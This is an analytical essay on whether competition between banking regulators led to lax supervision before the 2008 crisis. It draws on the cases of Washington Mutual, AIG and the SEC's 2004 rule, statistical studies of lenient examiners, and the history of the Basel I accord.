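A dispute over mortgage guidance provides better evidence that the choice of agency mattered. In late 2005 the OCC proposed that all the federal agencies tell lenders to check whether borrowers could still afford their payments after a low introductory rate ended. Reich objected that thrifts knew how to manage such loans, and the proposal stalled for months. The OTS used figures that Washington Mutual had supplied to argue that strong restrictions would reduce the bank's business.

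The agencies finally issued the guidance in the autumn of 2006. The other agencies told their banks to comply promptly, but the OTS gave thrifts more time. Washington Mutual had calculated that compliance would cut its lending volume by 33%, and its chief risk officer argued for waiting until the bank had to act. By the time the OTS made the guidance effective for thrifts, the market for subprime loans had frozen.

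The FDIC also wanted a closer look at the bank, and its incentive was different because it would have to repay depositors if the bank failed. An internal OTS email from January 2006, listed in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' hearing exhibits, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), reads "Absolutely no FDIC participation" in examinations of thrifts with the two best ratings, which included Washington Mutual. The OTS later denied an FDIC examiner access to the bank's data and refused for several months to give him space at its offices. By September 2008 the FDIC was considering whether the failure might use up its entire insurance fund of about $45 billion, but JPMorgan Chase bought the bank.

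### AIG and its savings bank

The insurer AIG came under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) by buying a small savings and loan, or thrift, in about 1999. The purchase made AIG a thrift holding company, so the OTS became responsible for supervising the whole group, including a derivatives business that AIG ran largely from London.

Much of that business consisted of credit default swaps. The seller of a swap collects a regular fee and promises to pay the buyer if a particular loan or security defaults. If AIG sold protection on $100 of mortgage securities for $0.10 a year, it would need 200 years of fees to cover a $20 loss. In a boom, the fees look like nearly free income. The OTS official who led the unit overseeing AIG later said that he had missed the possible impact of the swaps, which ProPublica says eventually sank the company. The US government rescued it in September 2008.

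AIG also faced looser capital rules than it would have if it had owned an ordinary bank. The Federal Reserve required most bank holding companies to meet fixed minimum ratios across the whole group. The OTS set no fixed minimum for thrift holding companies, because it considered them too varied, and judged whether each one had a "prudential" amount of capital for its risks. As late as June 2008, an OTS official testified that an extensive review had found these companies' average capital levels to be strong.

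It is less clear that AIG bought the thrift to get this treatment. ProPublica describes the companies that came under the OTS, among them General Electric and General Motors, as shopping for a regulator. But without a bank or thrift, AIG would probably have had no federal supervisor for the whole group, only state regulators for its American insurance companies. It is hard to see who among them would have caught the swaps that the OTS missed. If AIG had bought a commercial bank instead, the Federal Reserve would have supervised it and it would have had to meet a fixed capital requirement. That requirement might have limited the swaps, or it might not have counted their risk.

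### How federal agencies set aside state lending laws

The OTS could also offer thrifts freedom from state lending laws, which it declared in 1996 no longer applied to federal thrifts. This made little difference at first, because few states had laws strong enough to matter. In 1999 North Carolina passed the first comprehensive state law against predatory lending, and by the end of 2005 another 28 states and the District of Columbia had similar laws.

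Now the exemption was valuable, and national banks wanted it too. They lobbied the OCC, which granted it in 2004. A second rule stopped states from enforcing even the state laws that still applied to national banks. (The Supreme Court upheld the first rule in 2007 and struck down part of the second in 2009.)

McCoy argues that the OCC had competitive reasons to agree, since it wanted state banks to convert to national charters and knew that national banks might become thrifts if it refused. The timing fits her argument, because the OCC acted after the thrifts' exemption had become worth switching for. This is the best American example of one regulator following another. But McCoy infers the OCC's motive mainly from its incentives, and she was testifying in favour of a bill to create a new consumer protection agency. A regulator could also want a single national rulebook for reasons unrelated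 to fees.

The exemption would have done less damage if the federal agencies had replaced the state laws with strict rules of their own. The OTS relied on guidance, which lenders could treat as advice. The OCC adopted a rule in 2004 against lending to people who could not afford to repay, but McCoy considers it too vague to have had much effect. The detailed restrictions in the main federal statute against abusive mortgages covered only about 1% of subprime loans.

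The OCC and the OTS claimed that federal charters led to better lending. McCoy tested this with FDIC data on four kinds of institution, comparing the share of home loans that were at least 30 days overdue or that the lender no longer expected to collect in full. Federal thrifts had the worst record from 2006 to 2008 and national banks the second worst, and both were exempt from state law. Among the institutions that were not exempt, state thrifts did better than either federal group in 2007 and 2008, and state banks had the lowest rates in all three years.

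This is good evidence against the agencies' claim, but only weak evidence that the exemption caused the difference. The comparison does not adjust for where the banks lent, what kinds of loan they made or how large they were. Many state banks were small community banks that did little risky lending. McCoy says it is unclear whether state banks under the Federal Reserve did well because of its examiners, their limited risky lending or the state laws. The data also cover only loans held by banks and thrifts, so they leave out many of the worst loans, which lenders had sold to investors, and loans made by independent mortgage companies. She acknowledges that these companies, which did have to follow state law, may have had even higher default rates in some states.

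### Did the SEC let investment banks borrow more?

Many writers on the crisis blame a 2004 decision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator. They usually say that brokers could borrow no more than about 12 times their capital until the SEC lifted this limit for the five largest investment banks, whose leverage then rose to more than 30. Leverage here means a firm's assets divided by its equity, or owners' capital. At 30 to 1, a fall of about 3.3% in asset values wipes out the equity.

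Competition was part of the background. Henry Paulson, then head of Goldman Sachs, had urged the SEC to change its capital rule, calling it "the single most important factor in driving significant parts of our business offshore", in testimony quoted by the blog This Modern World. The firms also needed a group-wide supervisor if they wanted their European operations to avoid EU oversight, as SEC Actions explains in *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority*. The SEC offered to supervise them, and Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns accepted. In return, their brokerage subsidiaries could use a new method of calculating capital.

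Under the standard method, a broker worked out its capital in four steps:

1. It started with its net worth, its assets minus its liabilities, and added certain debts that ranked behind its other obligations.
2. It subtracted assets that it could not quickly turn into cash.
3. It subtracted a "haircut" from each of its own investments, a percentage set by the SEC to allow for a fall in price.
4. It compared what was left, its net capital, with the required minimum. For most brokers that held customers' accounts, this was 2% of the money that customers owed them, or $250,000 if that was higher.

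The 2004 programme changed the third step by letting the five firms calculate haircuts with their own risk models. The SEC estimated that this would cut their deductions by about 40% on average. Suppose a broker had 100 left after the second step and the old haircuts took away 50. The new ones would take away 30, raising its net capital from 50 to 70. The broker could pass the extra 20 to another part of the group, or hold two-thirds more of the same investments and still report net capital of 50.

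The SEC did grant relief, but it did not remove a limit on total leverage. According to GAO, the five firms and their brokers faced no simple cap on assets relative to equity before or after 2004. The famous 12-to-1 figure was used to calculate minimum capital, and the SEC did not change that calculation. Erik Sirri, who directed the SEC division in charge of the programme, said that the agency "did not undo any leverage restrictions in 2004". The economist Andrew Lo used the episode as an example of how easily a mistake about the crisis could spread.

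Kwak (2012), who had co-written a book on the crisis, replied in *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* that Sirri's statement was true "only in a very narrow sense". He argued that the expected cut in haircuts could have let the groups expand without raising more capital. He thought the effect might have been small, but that nobody could tell how small.

The other main rebuttal is that leverage had been just as high in the 1990s. GAO's figures for four of the five firms show assets for each dollar of equity at the end of the financial year (the averages are simple averages of the four):

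| Firm | 1998 | 2003 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 34.5 | 18.7 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Lehman Brothers | 28.4 | 23.7 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
| Merrill Lynch | 30.9 | 17.2 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 31.9 |
| Morgan Stanley | 22.5 | 24.2 | 27.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Average | 29.1 | 21.0 | 23.6 | 25.7 | 30.6 |

GAO points out that three of the four firms had more leverage in 1998 than in 2006. This disproves the idea that the old rule had kept leverage down to 12, but it does not show that leverage before the crisis was normal or safe. Kwak notes that 1998 was also a crisis year, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. The comparison also depends on the choice of year, since by the end of 2007 only Goldman was below its 1998 level.

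The timing is a bigger problem for the common claim. GAO dates the programme's operation from 2005, but average leverage had already risen by 2.6 during 2004, compared with 2.1 over the next two years combined. Some firms may have acted early, since they knew by then that the change was coming. The large jump came in 2007, and more than half of it was at Merrill Lynch. The crisis had begun by then, and losses raise leverage by shrinking equity, even if a firm borrows nothing more.

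SEC staff told GAO that the brokers had generally not used their lower haircuts to take on larger positions, and that most of the brokers' leverage came from lending to customers and other deals secured by collateral. Officials at one of the firms attributed its higher leverage to market conditions and business opportunities. Both groups had a reason to play down the rule's effect, but the figures are at least consistent with what they said.

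The SEC's defence is weaker on supervision, though the programme did add some requirements. Sirri (2009), in *Testimony Concerning Lessons Learned in Risk Management Oversight at Federal Financial Regulators*, told the Senate that each broker had to keep at least $5 billion of capital before haircuts, and that no firm fell below this. The SEC also expected each group to keep a capital ratio of at least 10% under the Basel standards. Each group needed enough liquid assets to survive for a year without new unsecured borrowing.

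But the SEC had assumed that lenders would always accept good collateral. In March 2008 they stopped accepting it from Bear Stearns, which had to sell itself to JPMorgan Chase. Sirri conceded that supervisors had not expected a run on a well-capitalised securities firm. The SEC's inspector general found that staff had known about Bear Stearns's high leverage and concentration in mortgage securities but "did not take actions to limit these risk factors", the Los Angeles Times reported in *SEC faults itself in Bear debacle*. Sirri's division called the inspector general's report fundamentally flawed.

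Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, blamed firms' freedom to leave the programme whenever they liked. He said in the *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that this had "diminished the perceived mandate" of the supervisors. His explanation is plausible, because an agency that can supervise firms only with their consent has less power to insist. It also moves responsibility from the SEC to Congress, which had not given the agency legal authority over the groups.

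Without the programme, no American agency would have supervised these groups as a whole. They would have needed either a European supervisor for their European business or a different structure. The FSA's record with RBS gives little reason to think it would have been stricter in that role.

### Would another regulator have been stricter?

Countrywide switched regulators to get lighter regulation, and the national banks got it without switching. The investment banks also chose their supervisor and were allowed smaller haircuts (deductions for risk when calculating capital), though there is little evidence that these drove their leverage. Washington Mutual and IndyMac were already thrifts, so the question in their cases is whether another agency would have stopped them.

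The OCC's record suggests that it might not have. The OCC pushed for the mortgage guidance that the OTS resisted, but large national banks kept making the kind of loans it discouraged. In 2006, 62.6% of the main home-purchase loans made by National City Bank and its subsidiary were high-priced subprime loans, and by October 2008 only a takeover could save the bank. The Treasury's inspector general criticised the OCC for failing to take formal action while problems were still manageable, and the OCC's head conceded that there had been "shortcomings". But the OCC also depended on fees, so its leniency does not rule out competition as a cause.

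The Federal Reserve is a better test, because it did not rely on fees from the banks it supervised. From 1994 it had the power to ban unfair or deceptive mortgage practices by every lender in the country, so no lender could have escaped a ban by changing regulator. Edward Gramlich, one of its governors, urged its chairman, Alan Greenspan, to use this power. Greenspan preferred non-binding guidance, and the Federal Reserve did not issue binding rules until July 2008. That October, Greenspan told Congress that he had been wrong to trust lenders' self-interest to protect their shareholders.

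Many lenders were outside federal bank supervision. Banks, thrifts and their affiliates made only about 54% of higher-priced home loans in 2006, and independent lenders made the rest. A stricter OTS would not have stopped these independent lenders, but the Federal Reserve had power that it did not use. *Financial Bubbles, Crashes, and Reform*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, therefore goes too far when it describes subprime securitisation as beyond the effective reach of every agency because it began with independent brokers whom nobody oversaw. Competition for charters helps to explain why the OTS was slower than other agencies to restrict risky mortgages, but it is a poorer explanation for the leniency that the Federal Reserve shared.

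## Statistical studies of lenient bank supervision

A bank that plans to take risks may look for a regulator that will allow them, as Countrywide did when it moved to the OTS. If banks under a lenient agency fail more often, the leniency may have caused the failures or only attracted risky banks. To tell which, economists need to study banks that did not choose their examiner. Thousands of American banks fit this description because a scheduling rule in the law determines who examines them.

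### The same bank under two examiners

In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) studied American banks with state charters, which have both a state and a federal supervisor. The Riegle Act of 1994 led the two to take turns examining each bank, so that banks did not face both in one year. Banks are examined every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks.

State and federal examiners take turns on a schedule that the bank does not choose and that does not depend on its condition, so a declining bank is as likely to get a state examiner as a federal one. The economists could therefore compare how state and federal examiners applied the same rules to the same bank about a year apart.

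Every examination ends in a CAMELS rating, which runs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The study used about 45,000 ratings of 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. On average, federal examiners rated the same bank 0.095 points worse than state examiners did. Ratings seldom change, so this gap is about a third of the usual variation in one bank's rating over time. The gap was widest for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

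Federal examiners also made 3,665 downgrades to the states' 2,281, or 1.6 times as many (rounded up to "almost twice" in the paper's abstract). State examiners made more of the upgrades, so a typical bank's rating fell and rose repeatedly, as federal examiners lowered it and state examiners partly reversed the change.

State regulators, whose professional association commented on an earlier draft (CSBS 2012), objected to some of the data and complained of bias because two of the four economists worked at Federal Reserve Banks. But the gap was the same size at banks where the federal examiner came from the FDIC, so loyalty to the Federal Reserve does not convincingly explain it.

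### The effect on capital

A lower rating matters little if the bank carries on as before. The economists therefore compared each bank's accounts in the quarters after a federal examination with those after a state one:

| Measure | Average | Difference under a federal examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 capital, % of risk-weighted assets | 16.09 | +0.066 |
| Tier 1 capital, % of all assets | 10.44 | +0.047 |
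| Return on assets, % | 0.96 | −0.017 |
| Loans at least 90 days overdue or no longer accruing interest, % of loans | 1.16 | +0.038 |
| Loan growth, % | 2.96 | No clear difference |

The signs are consistent with the claim, but the differences are tiny. Banks held about 16.1 of capital for every 100 of risk-weighted assets in either case, and the federal examiner added less than 0.07. Both capital results are statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds.

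Federal examiners probably made banks admit to bad loans sooner, rather than causing loans to go bad. If so, a bank's reported capital under a state examiner slightly overstates its protection, because the bank has not yet recorded some of its losses. Federal examiners also had no clear effect on loan growth, which is evidence against the worry that tough supervision sharply reduces lending, at least over a year or so.

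The comparison may understate the effect, because a year is a short time to change a bank and some banks began adjusting their expenses and bad-loan figures two quarters before federal examiners were due. However, Agarwal and colleagues found little sign of early adjustment in the capital figures.

A second test avoids the short intervals. Before the rotation began, federal regulators oversaw state-chartered banks all the time, and afterwards they examined them only every other turn. The economists compared these banks with similar national banks and thrifts, whose oversight had not changed, for two years before and after the rotation began. Ratings improved by 0.081 points, and the share of bad loans that banks reported fell by 0.15 percentage points. Equity fell by 0.02% of assets, but the margin of error was several times larger. Facing the tougher federal examiners half as often made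 banks look healthier on paper, with no detectable effect on their capital.

Only banks with a rating of 1 or 2 take part in the rotation, and most are small. In 1996 those in the FDIC's group had average assets of $95 million and an average tier 1 ratio of 16%, more than twice the 7.3% that RBS reported at the end of 2007. An examiner has little reason to demand more capital from a bank that already has plenty. The effect could well be larger at a big bank with little capital to spare, but the rotation cannot show whether it is.

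### Leniency and failure

The gap between federal and state ratings was much wider in some states than in others. In states with a wider gap, more banks failed, banks had repaid less of their crisis bailout money, and the FDIC sold troubled banks' assets at larger discounts. A failure rate higher by one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) went with a gap about 40% wider.

This is a correlation between states, and local slumps could explain it by causing both bank failures and leniency, even if the leniency itself did no harm. The study found that state examiners became more lenient when the local economy was weak. A rise of one standard deviation in unemployment widened the gap by around 50%, and a similar fall in house-price growth widened it by around 20%.

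In a better test, the economists followed individual banks to see whether the average gap between a bank's past federal and state ratings predicted later trouble. A gap one standard deviation larger raised the likelihood of the bank becoming a "problem bank" by 40%. The result held after they controlled for the bank's earlier ratings and for how much its examiners disagreed in either direction, since such disagreement might simply reflect a complicated business.

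The leniency did come before the trouble, but a problem bank is defined as one rated 4 or 5, so the outcome partly depends on the same examiners whose strictness the study is measuring. Actual failures were too rare to use. The result could mean that the state examiner delayed a correction that would have saved the bank, or only that the federal examiner was quicker to spot a bank that was beyond saving.

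Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that interpreting the state comparisons as cause and effect would require further assumptions. They also worded their explanation more cautiously over time. In 2013 they wrote that the difference between regulators "arises because of" concern for the local economy and a lack of resources, but in the abstract of the published version they wrote only that it "is related to" these factors.

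### Was competition the reason?

State regulators could be lenient for reasons unrelated to attracting banks. Concern for local jobs had the largest measured effect. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard, though the evidence for this was weaker. The economists found no support for the theory that examiners are lenient because they hope banks will hire them. Examiners in lenient states were less likely to move to the financial industry.

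Two results do fit competition between regulators. States that gained more state-chartered banks, whether newly founded or relocated, had more lenient examiners. State examiners were also about 30% more lenient, relative to federal ones, towards a bank one standard deviation larger than average. Competition could explain the second result because state agencies are funded by fees that rise with a bank's assets, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge for examinations. A large bank can also switch charter more easily, because the cost of switching is mostly fixed. But large banks employ more local people and are harder to understand, so the size result fits the other explanations just as well.

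Research on banks that switch regulators takes up the question directly. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Richard Rosen and Marcelo Rezende as suggesting that banks shop for softer treatment by changing charter, merging or relocating. Yet in the rotation sample such moves were few, and the banks that made them were no more likely to have had a federal examiner than a state one at the time. If a harsh federal examination regularly drove banks away, the moves should have bunched after federal turns. (A state-chartered bank does not escape federal examiners merely by moving to another state, which may be part of the reason.)

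The economists also extended their data to 11,628 banks and thrifts, including those under the OCC and the OTS. They could not use rotation for this comparison, so they relied partly on banks that changed charter. They estimated that the OTS rated the same institution 0.15 points more leniently than a state regulator, but with a standard error of 0.14. The true gap could be much larger than the one between federal and state examiners, or it could be zero. The estimate is therefore too imprecise to show whether the OTS was unusually lenient with thrifts like Washington Mutual, and the case records remain the better evidence.

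### Money that crosses borders

Banks can also take advantage of lighter rules by sending money abroad. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) tracks lending and investment by banks from 26 countries in 120 others between 1996 and 2007. It measures regulation using three worldwide surveys of bank supervisors that covered capital rules, limits on banks' activities, supervisors' powers and other topics.

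Banks' holdings grew faster where the home country had stricter rules and the destination had lighter ones. This held for both limits on activities and capital rules. The 301 large banks were also more likely to have a branch or subsidiary in a country with lighter regulation.

Differences in regulation mattered much more when the destination had an advanced economy and strong legal protection for property and creditors. London and New York had both, so lighter regulation could attract business there.

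The main weakness is that causation could run the other way, if governments change their rules in response to the money coming in. To address this, Houston and colleagues controlled for fixed differences between countries, compared changes in rules with changes in lending, and used instrumental variables, which use only the variation in rules that lending should not have caused. The result held, though they concede that such problems are hard to eliminate.

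Two other studies had similar findings. *The Role of Regulatory Arbitrage in U.S. Banks' International Lending Flows* (2015) covers the most internationally active American banks in 82 countries from 2003 to 2013, and finds that they were more likely to enter markets with laxer capital and disclosure rules. Karolyi and Taboada's *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions* (2015) examines 916 deals in which a bank took majority control of a foreign one, and finds that the buyers tended to come from the more strictly regulated countries. Karolyi concluded that not every form of regulatory arbitrage is a cause for concern. For example, a strictly supervised buyer might improve the bank it takes over.

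Banks evidently move in response to differences in rules, though Carruthers and Lamoreaux had found that firms rarely do. But none of the three studies tests whether governments then loosen their rules to attract banks, or whether the banks end up with less capital.

### When strict rules send risk abroad

Ongena, Popov and Udell (2013), in *When the cat's away the mice will play*, studied the quality of the loans that banks make abroad. A bank that faces strict rules at home might lend just as cautiously abroad, or it might take risks there that it cannot take at home.

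Central and eastern Europe is a good place to study whether the rules in a bank's home country affect its lending abroad, because foreign banks controlled around 80% of the region's banking assets by 2008. One study covered 155 banks and 9,613 firms in 1,976 places across 16 countries. It compared firms within the same country, such as those in a Czech town dominated by a Belgian-owned bank and those in another dominated by an Austrian-owned bank. Czech rules applied in both towns, so a difference in lending might reflect the rules in Belgium and Austria. The economists treated firms without audited accounts as the riskier borrowers.

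Unaudited firms found it easier to borrow where the local banks' home countries put tight limits on bank activities. In a November 2011 draft, Ongena and colleagues estimated that an unaudited firm was 6.9% less likely to be turned down for a loan, or discouraged from applying, when those home-country limits were at the 75th percentile of strictness in the sample rather than the 25th.

Banks also had lower lending standards abroad when their home countries made it easy for competitors to enter the market, which is a form of lighter regulation. Strict rules alone therefore do not explain why banks take more risk abroad. The economists suggest that strict rules and easy entry both reduce profits at home, so banks take more risk elsewhere to make up for it.

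The evidence on capital rules, which matter most for safety margins, was weak. Strict capital rules had no clear effect in the main tests. Among banks with weak supervision at home, they made an unaudited firm 58.6% less likely to be refused credit, but this result was statistically significant under only one of three ways of weighting the banks, which makes it too uncertain to rely on.

One problem is that the survey of firms did not record which bank had turned a firm down, so the economists had to assume that firms dealt with banks in the same town, usually in proportion to each bank's number of branches. In Kuresaare, Estonia, two Swedish banks had three branches between them and a Finnish bank had one, so the economists treated every firm there as facing home-country rules that were three-quarters Swedish and one-quarter Finnish.

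In an earlier draft, *Bank Risk-Taking Abroad* (2011), the same economists concluded that lax regulation at home led to riskier lending abroad. That draft used a broader index, which mixed barriers to entry with controls on interest rates and capital flows. The finding about barriers to entry held when the index changed, but the overall conclusion became nearly the opposite. The study is fair evidence that home rules affect lending abroad, but it is little help in judging whether stricter rules make that lending safer.

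### Did national rules predict who suffered in the crisis?

Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *The credit crisis around the globe*, compared the share returns of large banks across the world from July 2007 to December 2008. If light regulation had left banks badly exposed, those from lightly regulated countries should have done worse in the crisis. Differences in national regulation were generally uncorrelated with performance, except that large banks from countries with more restrictions on banks' activities did better and cut their lending less.

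This result is the hardest to reconcile with the claim. Even the exception supports the claim only weakly, because earlier work by Barth, Caprio and Levine, which Ongena and colleagues cite, had linked the same kind of restriction to a higher probability of a major banking crisis.

The study does not show that light regulation was harmless either. It measures share returns, and a supervisor who forces a bank to raise capital in a crisis may make the bank safer at its shareholders' expense. In the abstract of a 2009 draft, Beltratti and Stulz suggested that this might be why banks in countries with more powerful supervisors had worse returns. They also found that in the month after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, banks from countries with stronger capital supervision did better.

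National measures of regulation also miss much of what went wrong. An index of British rules would not show how few people supervised RBS. If most countries were too lax in the same way, a comparison between them would not show this either. Beltratti and Stulz say that their study does not focus on why the crisis happened. The economist Gary Gorton pointed out in his discussion of the draft that the sample left out banks with few deposits, such as Northern Rock.

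Their results for individual banks give the claim more support. Banks with less leverage did better in the crisis. In the draft, large banks that had more tier 1 capital and relied more on deposits at the end of 2006 also did better. A larger safety margin seems to have protected banks, even though the strictness of their country's rules poorly predicted how they would fare.

### Regulators with orders to promote growth

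Some governments now ask financial regulators to promote growth or competitiveness as well as safety, as Britain has done since 2023. In an article for Warwick Business School, the economist John Thanassoulis wrote that such mandates can loosen or tighten oversight. His conclusion comes from a model of competing regulators that he built with Cañón Salazar and Tanaka, not from a study of actual regulators.

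In the model, one regulator cares more about growth than the other. If its government pushes it to care even more, the cautious regulator expects to lose the competition for mobile banks, so it makes less effort to attract them and becomes stricter. If the cautious regulator is pushed instead, it competes harder and both become more likely to offer easy terms. Thanassoulis gives the example of a London that cares more about growth than the EU does but less than Hong Kong does. More pressure on London would lead to stricter oversight of banks choosing between London and the EU, and looser oversight of banks choosing between London and Hong Kong.

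Cañón Salazar and colleagues compared how often real regulators used words about growth and words about safety in their annual reports. Hong Kong and Singapore ranked as the most focused on growth, the EU and Britain as the most focused on stability, and the United States in the middle. By that ranking, Britain is the cautious regulator whose growth mandate is most likely to set off a round of loosening.

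The researchers did not measure whether supervision became looser, banks held less capital or more banks failed. Word counts are also a weak guide to conduct. A count of words in annual reports would miss the FSA's plainest boast about its light supervision, which it made in a letter to the prime minister.

*Global financial centre and its regulators* (Cañón Salazar, Thanassoulis and Tanaka, 2025), a summary for the Bank of England's blog, states that the model rules out a race to the bottom only if financial instability is very costly. Thanassoulis wrote in his article that such a race does follow if regulators think a bank failure would do little damage. Before 2008, the FSA's board saw little danger of a lending freeze, so the model's main restraint would have been at its weakest just when regulators most needed it.

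### How strong are the links?

The studies provide strong evidence that supervisors can apply the same rules to the same bank with different severity, but only weak evidence that leniency leads to thin capital. The best-designed study found a difference in capital of less than 0.07 percentage points, in small banks with capital to spare, and no clear change when the tougher examiner came half as often.

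There is stronger evidence that thin capital makes a crisis worse for a bank. Banks with less leverage did better in 2007 and 2008, though they may also have been more careful in other ways. Lenient supervisory ratings tended to come before trouble at individual banks, which is moderate evidence that leniency delays correction but does not establish that it caused the failures.

The evidence that competition causes this leniency is even weaker. Money and branches do move to places with lighter rules, which gives governments a motive to relax theirs, but none of these studies shows a government loosening its rules because another had done so. Among American state regulators, local unemployment explains more of the leniency than any sign of competition for banks.

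## How banking regulators agreed on common minimum standards

Fear of foreign competition shaped bank capital rules long before London and New York began comparing their regulators in the 2000s. In the early 1980s, supervisors in several countries thought their banks held too little capital, but each hesitated to demand more while foreign banks could hold less. In *International Financial Regulation and Stability* (2002), Patricia Jackson, a Bank of England official, described the danger as "competition in laxity", in which supervisors without an agreed minimum would come under intense pressure to relax their standards gradually.

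In 1988 twelve countries agreed to require their internationally active banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, negotiated the details of the agreement, now called Basel I. The central banks of the Group of Ten (G10), the leading industrial economies, had set up the committee in 1974 after the failure of a small German bank, Herstatt, disrupted currency markets around the world.

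### Why no country wanted to be strict alone

The big banks competed directly for syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one large borrower. Jackson reports a concern that banks with less capital were undercutting the rest. If two banks each want to earn their owners 15% a year on capital, one that backs a loan of 100 with 3 of capital needs a yearly profit of 0.45, and one that backs it with 6 needs 0.90. The second bank saves some interest because it borrows slightly less, but this covers only part of the difference, so it still has to charge more or accept a lower return.

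Countries that raised capital requirements on their own found their banks losing market share to foreign ones, as Herring recounts in *International Coordination of Financial Supervision* (2017). American and British bankers worried most about Japanese banks, whose share of international bank assets rose from 5% in 1980 to 38% in 1988. Thin capital was part of the reason, but Japanese banks also benefited from low interest rates at home, a strong yen and Japanese manufacturers they could follow abroad.

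The push for an agreement began in the US Congress. By the early 1980s, when Latin American governments could no longer service their debts, the nine largest American banks had lent Mexico, Argentina and Brazil the equivalent of 140% of the banks' capital, according to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*. The administration wanted Congress to put another $8.4 billion into the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which would lend to the debtors so they could keep paying the banks. Members of Congress did not want to be seen bailing out bankers, so they demanded stricter capital rules in return.

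The banks protested that this would put them further behind their foreign rivals. Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, gave a similar warning (Blom, *Banking on the public*, 2011). In a 1983 law, Congress provided for a capital standard for American banks and told the Federal Reserve to seek an international one. Congress responded to the worry about competitiveness by asking for heavier regulation abroad, whereas British ministers with the same worry twenty years later argued for lighter supervision at home.

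### The deal between New York and London

Volcker took the idea to the Basel Committee in March 1984, and one insider said the other members greeted it "with a yawn". Volcker also suggested that banks hold capital of at least 5% of all their assets, but the central bank governors rejected this, according to *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*. Each country defined capital differently, and the committee's earlier attempt to accommodate them all had produced six tiers of capital and seven categories of assets.

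The Federal Reserve then turned to the Bank of England, which already weighted assets by risk and supervised banks in London, the European city with the most American banks. After three months of talks, they announced a joint proposal in January 1987. In *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987), the Bank said it was responding to "growing demands" from international banks for supervisors to align their rules. The Bank's *Agreed proposal of the US Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities and the BoE* expressed hope that other countries would follow.

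Other countries had a strong reason to agree to common standards. New York and London were the two most important international financial centres, and Blom sees a "not-always-subtle threat" that banks from countries with different rules would lose access to both. The United States delayed licences for several Japanese banks seeking to enter its market. Japan's Ministry of Finance then joined the negotiations.

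The ministry bargained hard over what would count as capital. Japanese banks owned shares that had risen greatly in value, and Japan let them count 70% of their unrealised gains, meaning gains on shares they had not yet sold. The Americans and especially the British objected, because their own banks could not do this. In September 1987 the three countries settled on 45%, so a bank with 100 of unrealised gains could count 45 as capital, though that amount would shrink if share prices fell.

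Serious negotiations moved to the full Basel Committee only then. Markus Lusser, the vice-president of the Swiss National Bank, complained that this approach could make countries less willing to cooperate. The smaller members still won some concessions. The accord divided capital into tier 1, which was mainly shareholders' equity and disclosed reserves, and tier 2, which covered most of the items countries disagreed about. These included the Japanese gains, certain reserves against bad loans, and subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its other debts. At least half of a bank's required capital had to be tier 1.

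The 8% figure was a compromise too. Proposals had aimed for 10% in 1985 and 9% in 1987. The committee calculated that French and Japanese banks fell short of the levels under discussion, and that British and American banks could reach them only by counting subordinated debt. The economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote a history of the committee, argues that 8% "emerged naturally" because most banks already had between 7% and 10%. On either account, negotiators chose a number banks could meet rather than working out what losses a bank should be able to survive.

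The accord's main risk weights worked as follows:

| A loan of 100 to | Risk weight | Capital needed at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| The government of a developed country in the OECD | 0% | 0 |
| A bank in an OECD country | 20% | 1.6 |
| A home buyer, secured by a mortgage | 50% | 4 |
| A private company | 100% | 8 |

Herring gives several reasons why bank supervisors agreed when others did not. The countries on the committee accounted for roughly 90% of international banking, so only a few countries had to consent. They all regulated capital already and regarded it as a crucial buffer. The supervisors met in private and could carry out many of their early agreements without asking a parliament to change the law. Securities regulators, a much larger and more varied group, took longer to cooperate.

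No treaty backed the accord, but more than 100 countries eventually wrote it into their rules. Jackson reports that the average capital ratio in the G10 rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. That rise is far larger than the difference Agarwal and colleagues found between banks' capital under federal and state examiners. But a simple before-and-after comparison does not show how much of the rise the accord caused. The ratios were also less comparable across countries than they looked, because each country kept its own accounting rules for bad loans.

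Denmark, by contrast, weakened its rules to match the accord, so a common minimum can lead strict countries to loosen their rules as well as lead lax ones to tighten theirs.

### Public good or burden on Japan?

The political scientist Ethan Kapstein wrote the first influential account of the accord. In his version, supervisors increasingly recognised a shared danger, and the United States and Britain led the rest to a solution. A more stable banking system is a public good, since every country benefits from it whether or not that country contributed.

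Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that the accord arose more from American domestic politics than from any international market failure. Politicians wanted to satisfy taxpayers who resented the banks without putting those banks at a disadvantage, and a common standard would shift some of the cost to foreign competitors, chiefly Japanese banks. Oatley and Nabors add that the other countries agreed only after the United States had used its financial market power to make the existing arrangement untenable.

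The order of events supports them. Persuasion failed in 1984, and agreement came in 1987, once staying out had become a disadvantage. But if the aim was to burden Japanese banks, it does not seem to have worked. *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) found that the accord brought shareholders in Japanese banks a gain of 31.63% and had no significant effect on shareholders elsewhere. It concluded that Japanese banks had kept their pricing advantage. Japanese share prices were booming at the time, so the accord may not have produced all of that gain. Burdening Japanese banks could still have been the aim, even if the accord failed to do it.

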